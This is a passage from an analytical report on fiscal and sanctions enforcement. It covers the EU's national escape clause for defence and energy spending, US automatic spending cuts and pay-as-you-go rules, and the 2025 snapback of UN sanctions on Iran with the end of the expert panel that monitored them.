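Austria got the clause in February 2026 although it was already in a deficit procedure, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). Belgium, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia were also in the procedure when they got the clause in July 2025. For these countries, the clause loosens the corrective path, the spending limits that the Council imposed because their deficits were too high. Spain became the eighteenth user in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* (2026).

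### Working through Spain's figures

The text that set Spain's terms is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026). Spain may exceed its spending ceilings by as much as its defence spending has risen since 2024, measured as a share of GDP, and by no more than 1.5% of GDP. If $d_t$ is defence spending in year $t$ as a percentage of GDP, the allowance is

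$$A_t = \min(d_t - d_{2024},\ 1.5).$$

Spain reported defence spending of 0.9% of GDP in 2024 and 1.0% in 2025, so its allowance for 2025 was 0.1% of GDP, far below the cap.

Even that can change whether the Commission examines a country. Under the 2024 rules, it starts to examine a high-debt country once the control account shows the country more than 0.3% of GDP over its ceiling in one year, or 0.6% in total. Suppose Spain had gone over by 0.4% in 2025 (an invented figure). That would be enough to start an examination without the clause, but with it the account would record only 0.3%, which is within the tolerance.

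The allowance matters much more by 2028. The Commission projected that if Spain's extra spending rose steadily until it used the full 1.5%, the 2028 deficit would be 1.1% of GDP higher than on the agreed path, and debt 1.5% higher. For example, a deficit that would otherwise have been 2.2% of GDP would be 3.3%.

The clause does not change how statisticians measure the deficit, so Spain would still report 3.3%. But the Commission would treat the part above 3% as the result of permitted defence spending, so Spain could avoid a deficit procedure. A government that reached 3.3% by raising pensions would not have this protection.

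### Different verdicts under the same clause

The clause's protection for a government with a deficit above 3% of GDP depends on how much of the excess comes from defence. In November 2025 the Commission examined Germany, which was planning a deficit of 3.1%, and concluded that higher defence spending explained the excess, so it did not propose an excessive deficit procedure. At the same time it examined Finland, which was also using the clause, and found that defence explained only part of a much larger deficit. Finland later entered the procedure.

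Estonia seems to have planned around the allowance. Its 2026 budget aimed for a deficit of about 4.5% of GDP, the 3% limit plus the full 1.5%, with defence spending above 5%. It stayed out of the deficit procedure. Bulgaria also had the clause, but Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries* reports that in June 2026 the Commission was preparing to recommend a deficit procedure against it. Presumably defence did not account for enough of its excess.

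The Commission seems to be checking what the money is for, so these cases count against the idea that the clause has simply switched off the 3% limit. But Estonia's budget suggests that a government can come to treat an emergency allowance as part of the normal limit and plan to use all of it.

### From defence to energy

In May 2026 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked the Commission for more fiscal room to protect households and businesses from high energy prices, which had followed a war in the Middle East. In June the Commission made a narrower offer, which would let countries with the defence clause use up to 0.3% of GDP a year, and 0.6% in total over 2026 to 2028, for investments that reduce their dependence on fossil fuels. Agence Europe listed electricity networks and public aid for electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels among the examples. Spending that would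 increase fossil fuel use did not qualify.

Portugal, which had used the clause for defence since 2025, turned to it about a week later because of the energy crisis, according to Euronews' *Portugal triggers EU budget safeguard clause over energy crisis* (2026). Italy was in a more awkward position because it had not activated the defence clause and would have to do so before getting any budget room for energy measures. It also had a 2025 deficit of 3.1% of GDP and was hoping to leave a deficit procedure.

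The Commission issued guidelines in August. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reported that the energy allowance had to fit within the existing ceiling of 1.5% of GDP. A country that already uses the whole ceiling for defence can therefore spend more on energy under the clause only if it uses less of the ceiling for defence.

Italy applied for the clause on 11 September, and the Commission gave a positive assessment on 8 October. The Council approved the request on 9 November, making Italy the nineteenth country with the clause (Di Capua, 2026, *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*). Its finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, called this an Italian battle that would be useful to everyone (quoted in Bonini, 2026, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*). The Commission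 had also backed Greece's request to add energy to its existing clause, according to *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε ρήτρα διαφυγής για την ενέργεια αποκλειστικά για την Ελλάδα* (Pappous, 2026).

Greece and Italy wanted more, including room for direct help with energy bills. Other finance ministers had mixed reactions in October, and Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, told them that the EU could not keep creating new kinds of fiscal flexibility (Gaveas 2026, *Eurogroup*). The question then went to national leaders, who agreed after hours of negotiation that a country's particular circumstances could leave room for short-term, targeted support (Gaveas 2026, *Σύνοδος Κορυφής*). Greece and Italy could use that as an argument later, but they did not get a new exemption.

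### The two designs compared

| | General clause, 2020–2023 | National clause, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Pandemic, then energy prices and war | Defence needs after Russia's invasion, later also energy security |
| Countries covered | All members | Members that apply: 19 of 27 by November 2026 |
| Extra spending allowed | Any kind | Growth in defence spending, and some energy investment |
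| Ceiling | None | 1.5% of GDP a year |
| End date | None in the original decision | End of 2028, except for later deliveries |
| If nobody decides anything | The clause continues | The clause lapses |

The national clause is the better design in nearly every row of the table, but the open-ended clause suited the 2020 shock, whose size nobody could estimate. The national clause specifies how much extra a government can spend, on what, and until when. The Council also requires Spain to report its defence spending separately, so that the Commission can check that the extra money went to defence. Nobody could have made a similar check in 2020, when the clause covered wage subsidies, hospital equipment and tax cuts. But a ceiling of 1.5% of GDP would have been useless that spring, when output was down by 14%.

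The problem with the national clause is that the need it serves is growing. The pandemic hit every member at once and then faded, so the case for the general clause weakened each year even without a deadline. By contrast, most of the countries using the national clause belong to NATO, whose members agreed in 2025 to raise defence-related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, seven years after the clause ends. Article 26 is for exceptional circumstances, and a spending target for the next decade is hard to describe as exceptional.

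### Is the exemption becoming permanent?

Some drift has already happened. The number of countries using the clause has grown from 15 to 19, and a clause for individual countries now covers most of the Union. The permitted purposes, at first only defence, now include energy. The end date also has an exception. Spain may still exceed its ceilings after 2028 to pay for military equipment it ordered before the end of that year, and the Council set no date by which the equipment must arrive. The exception has a practical reason, since a fighter jet or a submarine can take many years to build, but it gives governments an incentive to sign long contracts in 2028.

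The European Fiscal Board raised a similar concern in March 2026. In *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans*, it drew attention to the "extensive interpretation" of the clause and warned that it should not lead to general fiscal loosening. The Board advised governments to start working out, before the clause expires, how to pay for permanently higher defence spending.

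The Commission argues that the clause is only meant to ease the transition to higher defence spending. It says the ceiling keeps the extra debt manageable and governments will have to make room in their budgets afterwards. According to the recommendation for Spain, further budget cuts or tax rises would probably be necessary after 2028. On 9 November, the day the ministers approved Italy's request, Dombrovskis called compliance with the fiscal rules "imperative" for their credibility (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs*, 2026).

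The Commission's verdicts on the 2027 budgets partly support this defence. In late November it found eight draft budgets compliant, including those of Italy, Greece and Estonia, and judged Germany and Finland "at risk of non-compliance", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). Germany and Finland have both activated the clause, so it does not excuse everything. The Netherlands, which has not activated it, also got a bad verdict. Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole*, noted the irony that all three had long been strict about other countries' budgets.

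"Permanent" is therefore too strong for now. The 1.5% ceiling has held even as the list of purposes has grown, and the Commission has resisted the requests that would have loosened the clause most. But these were fairly easy tests, because no government has yet had to give back the extra room to spend. In 2029 a country in the position projected for Spain would have a deficit 1.1% of GDP higher than planned. It would also have soldiers and equipment that it could not easily give up, and most of the other ministers in the Council would have the same problem. In 2003 France refused to accept a formal demand for a deficit cut of about that size. This time ministers would have a lawful alternative to refusing, because Article 26 lets them extend the clause by a year at a time, more than once.

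## Automatic spending cuts in the United States

The EU's 2011 reform made fines take effect unless ministers voted them down, but the Commission still had to propose a fine, and in 2016 it proposed one of zero. Since 1985 the US Congress has passed several budget laws that require no such proposal. They oblige the federal government to cut spending by a formula if it misses a budget target. The cuts take effect even if Congress does nothing.

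Automatic spending cuts in the United States are called sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025) describes how they work. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calculates the total cut required and divides it by all the spending that the law does not exempt. Every non-exempt programme then loses that percentage, although a few have special limits. If the government must cut $10 billion and has $200 billion of non-exempt spending, each programme loses 5%. If Congress has exempted half of that spending, the remaining programmes lose 10%.

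Automatic cuts are a crude way to save money, and the lawmakers who designed them knew it. Phil Gramm, a sponsor of the original law, said years later that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat to force a compromise. This makes the laws hard to judge, because if a cut never happened, the threat may have worked or Congress may have found a way around it.

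### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

By 1985 the federal deficit had reached $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP. That December Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in a bill that also raised the limit on federal borrowing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), the act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. In most years a forecast deficit more than $10 billion above the maximum would trigger automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester, with half the savings coming from defence. Social Security (the public pension), Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) and several other large programmes were exempt.

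The table shows the targets and what happened to each cut. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) traces the cuts year by year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 11.7, applied in full |
| 1987 | 144 | – | None required |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 20.0, replaced by a budget deal after two months |
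| 1989 | 72 | 136 | None required |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 16.1, reduced to 4.55 by a later law |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | About 83 forecast, avoided by a new law |
| 1992 | – | 28 | Targets no longer in force |
| 1993 | – | 0 | Targets no longer in force |

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the enforcement mechanism because it let an officer of Congress dictate the cuts to the president. The targets were also proving hard to reach. A new law in September 1987 gave the calculation to OMB and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. It also raised the 1988 deficit target to $144 billion, the same as the 1987 target. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that the new 1989 target was loose enough for Congress to avoid an automatic cut with very little effort.

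Congress could also meet a target on paper. The test relied on a forecast made at one point in the year, so selling assets or delaying payments counted as progress. In the three years with sequesters, the actual deficit exceeded the target by an average of about $60 billion.

The act did have an escape clause. Congress could use a fast-track resolution to suspend the limits if official forecasters expected output to shrink for two quarters in a row, or if growth had been below 1% for two quarters in a row. Some national officials later wanted numerical tests like these for the EU's clauses. But the US clause did not apply when the government missed its target in an ordinary year, so Congress had to change the law to get relief.

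The deficit target for fiscal 1991 was $64 billion, but the Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) projected a deficit of $165.2 billion. OMB's final estimate in October was $147.3 billion, which still required cuts of 34.7% to non-exempt defence programmes and 31.6% to other non-exempt programmes. At the time, the United States was sending troops to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In August officials had told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the threat of automatic cuts was mostly symbolic, and negotiators had already agreed to reduce the 1991 deficit by only $50 billion.

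In November 1990, Congress and President George H. W. Bush enacted a law to cut deficits by $500 billion over five years. It replaced the fixed deficit targets with caps on the spending that Congress approves each year, and with a rule that new tax and benefit laws must not add to the deficit overall. A recession could push the deficit past a Gramm-Rudman-Hollings target even if Congress had done nothing, whereas only new legislation could breach the 1990 rules.

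### The cuts of March 2013

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 came out of another dispute over the borrowing limit. It capped annual spending for ten years and told a joint committee of Congress to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later, half from defence and half from other spending. Each party therefore stood to lose spending it cared about, but the committee still failed to agree.

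In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts to 1 March and reduced them by $24 billion, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute. The cuts took effect on 1 March and removed $85 billion of funding, according to the Center's *Sequestration by the Numbers*.

From 2014, the act enforced most of its savings by lowering the annual caps, but Congress raised the caps in four deals. The increases below are two-year totals for each deal, in billions of dollars, calculated from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

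| Deal | Fiscal years | Defence | Other spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–2015 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| 2015 | 2016–2017 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 2018 | 2018–2019 | 165 | 131 | 296 |
| 2019 | 2020–2021 | 171 | 150 | 321 |

The even split was supposed to make both parties dread the cuts, but it also gave both a reason to lift the caps.

At first Congress paid for the increases in the spending caps. The Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits* cites official estimates that the higher caps in the 2013 deal would cost $62 billion and its other measures would save $85 billion. In the 2015 deal, the savings roughly matched the cost. In the 2018 deal, the higher caps cost $290 billion and the savings were only $38 billion.

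A smaller automatic cut still applies to "mandatory" spending, which continues under standing laws without annual approval. Congress originally meant the cut to end in 2021 but has extended it to 2032. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the latest round on 3 April 2026. It will take 2% from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, 8.3% from the defence accounts it covers and 5.7% from most others, a total of $38.24 billion.

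### The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act

The 2010 act revived the rule that new tax and benefit laws must not add to the deficit. OMB keeps running totals of these laws' average yearly cost on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. For example, laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten would add $2 billion a year to the five-year scorecard and $4 billion a year to the ten-year scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost when the year's session of Congress ends, the president must order spending cuts that offset the larger net cost.

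No president has ever had to order automatic cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept all or part of 82 laws off the scorecards, and five laws erased existing balances. Together these exclusions and erasures removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion from the ten-year one. The act's own exemption for emergencies accounts for only about a sixth of the five-year total. Nearly all the rest comes in roughly equal shares from exemptions Congress wrote into later laws and balances it erased.

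Congress used different methods for the two big tax laws. In December 2017, it included a clause in a separate funding law that kept that year's tax cuts off the scorecards. The tax cuts would have added almost $1.5 trillion to the ten-year total.

The July 2025 tax and spending law did go onto the scorecards. That August, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) calculated that the law would require $415 billion in cuts in 2026. The Pay-As-You-Go Act limits cuts to Medicare to 4%, or $45 billion, which left $370 billion to cut elsewhere. But exemptions left only about $120 billion available to cut, about $250 billion less than required.

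In November 2025, Congress set both Statutory Pay-As-You-Go scorecards to zero in the funding law that ended a government shutdown. The larger balance was $529 billion a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) subtracts the full balance in every column, leaving zero, and concludes that no cut is necessary.

Congress had used a slower version of the same method before. In 2022 it moved the balances for 2023 and 2024 to 2025 (Lynch 2026), and in December 2024 it erased them. Since Congress clears the balance before the session ends, the trigger never officially fires. The EU's finance ministers had to refuse the next step openly in 2003 because they could not change the French and German deficit figures the way Congress can change its balance.

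### Medicare's payment formula

A 1997 law tied Medicare's payments to doctors to a spending target. If total spending on doctors' services went over the target, the fee for each service would fall until Medicare had recovered the excess. The formula produced a 4.8% cut in 2002, the only one that took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that Congress passed from 2003 to April 2014 to override the cuts. Some lasted two years and others a single month, and Congress needed five to cover 2010.

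Overriding a cut made the next one larger. From December 2006 each override told Medicare to calculate the following fee as if the override had never happened. Suppose the formula calls for a 5% cut every year (an invented figure) and Congress freezes fees for three years. In the fourth year, doctors face all four cuts at once:

$$1-(1-0.05)^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

The cuts doctors actually faced were even larger, at 27.4% in January 2012, 26.5% in 2013 and 20.1% in 2014, and Congress stopped all three.

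Abolishing the formula looked expensive because official forecasts assumed the cuts would happen. In July 2012 the estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years was $273 billion. Spending on doctors then grew more slowly than expected, and by February 2013 the estimate had fallen to $138 billion. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015.

The law that replaced it set a fixed schedule of fee changes, including a freeze from 2020 to 2025. Joe Albanese told a House committee in 2023 that Congress had already overridden the schedule several times (*Testimony of Joe Albanese*). Average fees for most doctors will fall by 2.31% in 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), mostly because a temporary increase is ending. As of 19 November 2026, Congress had not provided money to prevent the cut.

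### Why the 2013 cuts went through

Stopping the 2013 cuts required a new law, which meant a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Republicans controlled the House, while Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House. Neither party liked the cuts, but Democrats wanted to replace part of them with higher taxes, and Republicans wanted different spending cuts. The cuts took effect while they argued. A minority in Washington could thus keep the penalty in place, whereas in 2003 a minority of votes in the Council had been enough to stop the deficit procedure.

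That can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 the default also favoured a cut and clearing the scorecards also took 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans had passed the tax law by a simple majority, under a special budget procedure. In The Center Square's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* (2025), Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a think tank, said that the provision ended up in a funding bill because it needed 60 votes. Republicans had only 53 senators, so they needed Democratic votes, and they got them by putting the provision in a bill that would reopen the government.

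The 2013 cuts probably took effect because enough Republicans preferred them to a deal that raised taxes. Congress probably avoided the 2025 cuts because hardly anyone in either party wanted to take $45 billion from Medicare, and it could set the scorecards to zero without agreeing on anything to replace the cuts. Even the 2013 outcome was short-lived, since Congress first raised the caps that December.

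### Penalties too severe to use

A common objection to automatic penalties is that everyone knows legislators will not let a very severe one take effect. The table lists the main cuts in rough order of severity.

| Automatic cut | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending, April 1991 | $13 per $1 million | Applied |
| Medicare doctors' fees, 2002 | 4.8% | Applied |
| Sequester for 1986 | 4.3% to 4.9% | Applied |
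| Sequester for 1990 | 4.3% to 5.3% | Reduced by more than two-thirds |
| Sequester of March 2013 | About 5% to 8% for most programmes | Applied, then eased |
| Sequester for 1988 | 8.5% to 10.5% | Replaced after two months |
| Medicare doctors' fees, 2012–2014 | 20.1% to 27.4% | Overridden |
| Sequester for 1991 | 31.6% to 34.7% | Replaced by a budget deal |
| Pay-as-you-go cut for 2026 | 4% of Medicare and all other non-exempt funding | Balance erased |

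The pattern fits the objection well. The cut that Congress avoided in 1990 and the one it allowed in 2013 were almost the same size in dollars, but by 2013 the federal budget was more than two and a half times as large. Severity does not explain everything, though. Congress overrode the Medicare formula in 2003, long before the cuts reached 20%. It also cancelled a 1.9% cut to international spending in 1991, although a drafting error had caused that cut.

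Exemptions make the problem worse because they concentrate the cuts on fewer programmes and leave supporters of the protected programmes with little reason to bargain.

Gramm would reply that the penalty only has to make people negotiate. The 1990 deal supports this, since it came just as the largest sequester was due and promised to save far more over five years than a one-year cut would have. *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* (Mitchell, 1990) also credits the 1985 act with slowing annual spending growth, after inflation, from 4% to 1.4%. That is weaker evidence, because a Congress worried enough to pass the act might have restrained spending without it.

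The Medicare overrides support the reply better than their number suggests. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2015), which campaigns for lower deficits, found that Congress had offset 98% of them since 2004, reducing deficits by a total of $165 billion. Some of those savings were gimmicks or were ten years away. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, because the overrides were often small parts of much larger bills. The American Action Forum accepted the $165 billion figure but complained that searching for savings every year could produce bad policy. Still, the formula seems to have saved real money without cutting doctors' fees after 2002.

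The threat of cuts under the pay-as-you-go act has achieved much less. It may have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, but it did not stop the tax laws of 2017 or 2025, and Congress gave up nothing to avoid the cuts. The Medicare threat produced savings because legislators usually insisted on offsetting the cost of each override. A severe penalty can therefore be useful even if nobody expects it to be imposed, as long as cancelling it requires giving something up.

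Lighter penalties are easier to carry out, but they may not change much. GAO's *Budget Issues* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors, found that the 1990 sequester had little effect on five civilian agencies, partly because their budgets had grown. The yearly cut to mandatory spending has remained in place since 2013, and Congress now treats it partly as a source of savings. All four deals that raised the spending caps also extended this cut to later years.

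## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a penalty that would be harder to cancel than the automatic cuts, most of which Congress avoided by passing another law. Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. If Iran later broke the limits, Russia or China would probably veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The Council therefore included a mechanism called snapback in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal.

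### How snapback works

An ordinary Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Snapback applies those rules to the opposite question. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, set out the text, and Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, describes the earlier dispute stage. The steps are:

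1. A party that thinks another is breaking the deal refers the matter to the Joint Commission, where the parties meet. This stage can take up to 35 days and may involve foreign ministers and an advisory board.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the party can notify the Security Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must.
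4. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can thus guarantee their return by vetoing the resolution in step 3, even if the other fourteen Council members vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". This default is much stronger than the one the EU adopted in 2011, which a qualified majority of ministers can overturn.

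The trigger is also easier to fire than a deficit limit, because a party only has to give notice that it believes there has been a breach. No inspector or court has to confirm the breach. However, no party is required to give notice, and the right to do so was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020 his administration tried to use snapback anyway. It argued, in a legal document that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that the text of Resolution 2231 gave the United States a fixed right to start the process. It said leaving the deal could not change that right, because the right came from the Council and the deal was a non-binding political arrangement.

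Most Council members replied that a state outside the deal was no longer a "participant State", the only kind entitled to give notice. The Council never voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. That September, the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but the UN did not restore them. A report by the Council's facilitator for the resolution later quoted the deal's remaining parties as calling it "fully in force". The Biden administration dropped the American claim in February 2021.

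The other members could not have won a vote, because the United States would have vetoed the resolution, so they could only deny that anyone had fired the trigger. Russia and China used the same approach five years later, with much less support.

### The European notice of August 2025

By 2025 there was little doubt that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The deal allowed it 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas used in enrichment), enriched to no more than 3.67%. By May 2025 its stockpile was more than 40 times the limit and included over 400 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

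France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) waited six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in 2019 before moving to restore UN sanctions. They referred Iran to the Joint Commission in January 2020 but did not then go to the Security Council, apparently because they hoped to save the deal. By 2025 they could not wait much longer, because they had to give notice by about mid-September for the 30 days to run out before the expiry date.

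On 8 August the E3 (2025) warned that they would act by the end of the month. They were also worried by Iranian officials' threats to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had done. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 for a limited time if Iran resumed negotiations and dealt with their most urgent concerns about its programme. Iran did not accept, and the three governments gave notice on 28 August. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) transmitted the notice to the Council.

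The 30 days gave Iran a last chance to bargain. On 9 September it signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Russia said the agreement covered every Iranian nuclear site, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The threat of sanctions had probably helped to produce this concession, but the European governments making the threat wanted more. France complained that Iran had still not resumed cooperation with the inspectors or revealed where about 450 kg of enriched uranium was.

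The Council voted on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the resolution until April 2026, and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same split.

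The proposal to continue sanctions relief received only four votes, too few to pass even without the three Western vetoes. The outcome depended on the Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to restore sanctions. Under the ordinary procedure, the nine members that opposed relief would have had just enough votes to restore the sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed their proposal.

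The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the six restored resolutions require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, bar it from using ballistic missile technology, restrict arms sales, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies.

### Was the notice valid?

Russia, China and Iran called the notice null and void. Polyanskiy (2025) made the fullest case for this on Russia's behalf in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, before the Europeans had sent the notice.

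Russia objected that a party must complete the dispute stage before going to the Council, and that the Joint Commission had never agreed to start it. The rules did not specify when the time limit for this stage began or which days counted towards it. The Europeans replied that they had referred Iran's breaches on 14 January 2020, that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day, and that the Commission had met several times that year, including at ministerial level.

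The Europeans' argument is stronger here. The deal lets any party refer a complaint and does not mention the others' consent. If the Commission had to agree, Iran could have blocked a case against itself, which would have defeated the purpose of snapback. Russia has a stronger case that the stage never finished, because the parties extended the time limit in January 2020 without setting a new deadline.

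The more awkward objection was that the E3 were in breach of the deal. Under its timetable, they and the EU should have lifted further sanctions on 18 October 2023 but did not. Polyanskiy cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice for the principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to meet its own obligations.

In their letters of 8 and 28 August, the Europeans said they had kept their commitments throughout. They pointed to INSTEX, a channel they had set up to support trade with Iran after the American withdrawal, but did not mention the missed date in 2023. They could have relied on paragraph 36 of the deal, which lets a party with an unresolved complaint stop performing its own commitments. But even if that paragraph allowed them to stop, their claim of unbroken compliance is hard to accept. Russia used the same paragraph to defend Iran,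 arguing that Iran had exceeded the limits in response to the American withdrawal and only after waiting a year.

That does not make their notice invalid. The resolution requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance, as the British representative told the Council. It does not require the participant to have kept its own commitments. The Americans failed to restore sanctions in 2020 because they had left the deal, whereas the Europeans were still in it. The charge of bad faith is a reasonable criticism of the Europeans' conduct but a weak legal argument against their notice.

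The Security Council has no court above it like the Court of Justice, which could annul the ministers' conclusions in the dispute over France and Germany. Each government has therefore acted on its own reading of Resolution 2231. Russia told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia, China and Iran later declared that the resolution had expired on 18 October and that the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme.

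UN officials, however, told member states that the old resolutions applied again, and they put the sanctions committee's website and lists back online. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records Iran's "categorical objection" to the notification and Russia's complaint that there was no basis for bringing back the committee.

### Who applies the sanctions

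The EU restored its corresponding sanctions on 29 September 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States also treat the UN measures as binding, and the United States had kept its own broad sanctions since 2018. At a Security Council meeting in March 2026, a speaker said that states from several regional groups were applying the measures, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). By June, Denmark, Greece and Latvia were among the Council's elected members defending the sanctions' legal force there, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

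Russia and China say there are no sanctions to apply. A Russian Foreign Ministry statement, circulated by Polyanskiy (2025) in *Letter dated 29 August 2025*, had already said that the European notice could not create obligations for other states. If the snapback was valid, Russia and China are reneging by refusing to apply the sanctions, because the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out the Security Council's decisions. By their own account, they are complying with a resolution that ended the sanctions permanently.

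Snapback made the legal return of sanctions almost impossible to block, but enforcing them depends on customs officers, banks and ministries in each country. In an American sequester, the government that orders a spending cut also controls the money. The Security Council, by contrast, has no officials who can freeze an account in Moscow or inspect a cargo leaving Shanghai. Its arms embargo has little effect if the states willing to sell Iran arms ignore it.

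Iran has also not accepted the obligations that the restored resolutions place on it. In autumn 2026 inspectors still could not verify the size or location of its enriched uranium stockpile. The bombing in June 2025 and the wider war in 2026 make it hard to tell how much the sanctions affected Iran's behaviour, but the sanctions have not yet led to the suspension and inspections that the resolutions require.

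### What happened to the monitors

The restored resolutions also brought back two bodies. The 1737 Committee, named after a 2006 resolution and made up of Council members, oversees the sanctions. A panel of independent experts is supposed to investigate violations for it. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that Resolution 2231 had no explicit provision for what would happen to these bodies after a snapback.

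Neither the committee nor the panel of experts has worked normally since. Appointing the experts requires consensus, which gave Russia and China a way to stop the panel without a formal veto. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but the Council's members never approved them. The United States also accused the two countries of blocking the committee's regular reports to the Council.

Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The table compares that vote with the earlier ones.

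| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed; sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 10 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
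| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel's mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed; mandate ended |

Russia and China were on the losing side of the first four votes. The two votes in 2026 on holding a meeting were procedural, so no veto applied. The last proposal was an ordinary resolution, so the usual default applied and the panel's mandate would lapse without a new decision. The drafters had protected the sanctions, but not the panel monitoring them, from a Russian or Chinese veto.

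Without the monitors, it is also harder to find out who is breaking the sanctions. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China wanted to hide their own prohibited cooperation with Iran. That may be true, but the United States is not a neutral source, and an impartial panel would have been the natural body to investigate the claim.

Supporters of the sanctions have looked for a substitute. In June 2026 Liberia proposed temporary reporting by UN officials. By 1 October the United States wanted a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One possible model is the team that a group of governments formed after a Russian veto ended the UN's North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team does not need Russian or Chinese approval. It could publish evidence of violations and help willing governments act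 on it, but it could not make Russia or China enforce sanctions that they say do not exist.

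## Withdrawal clauses in arms control and other treaties

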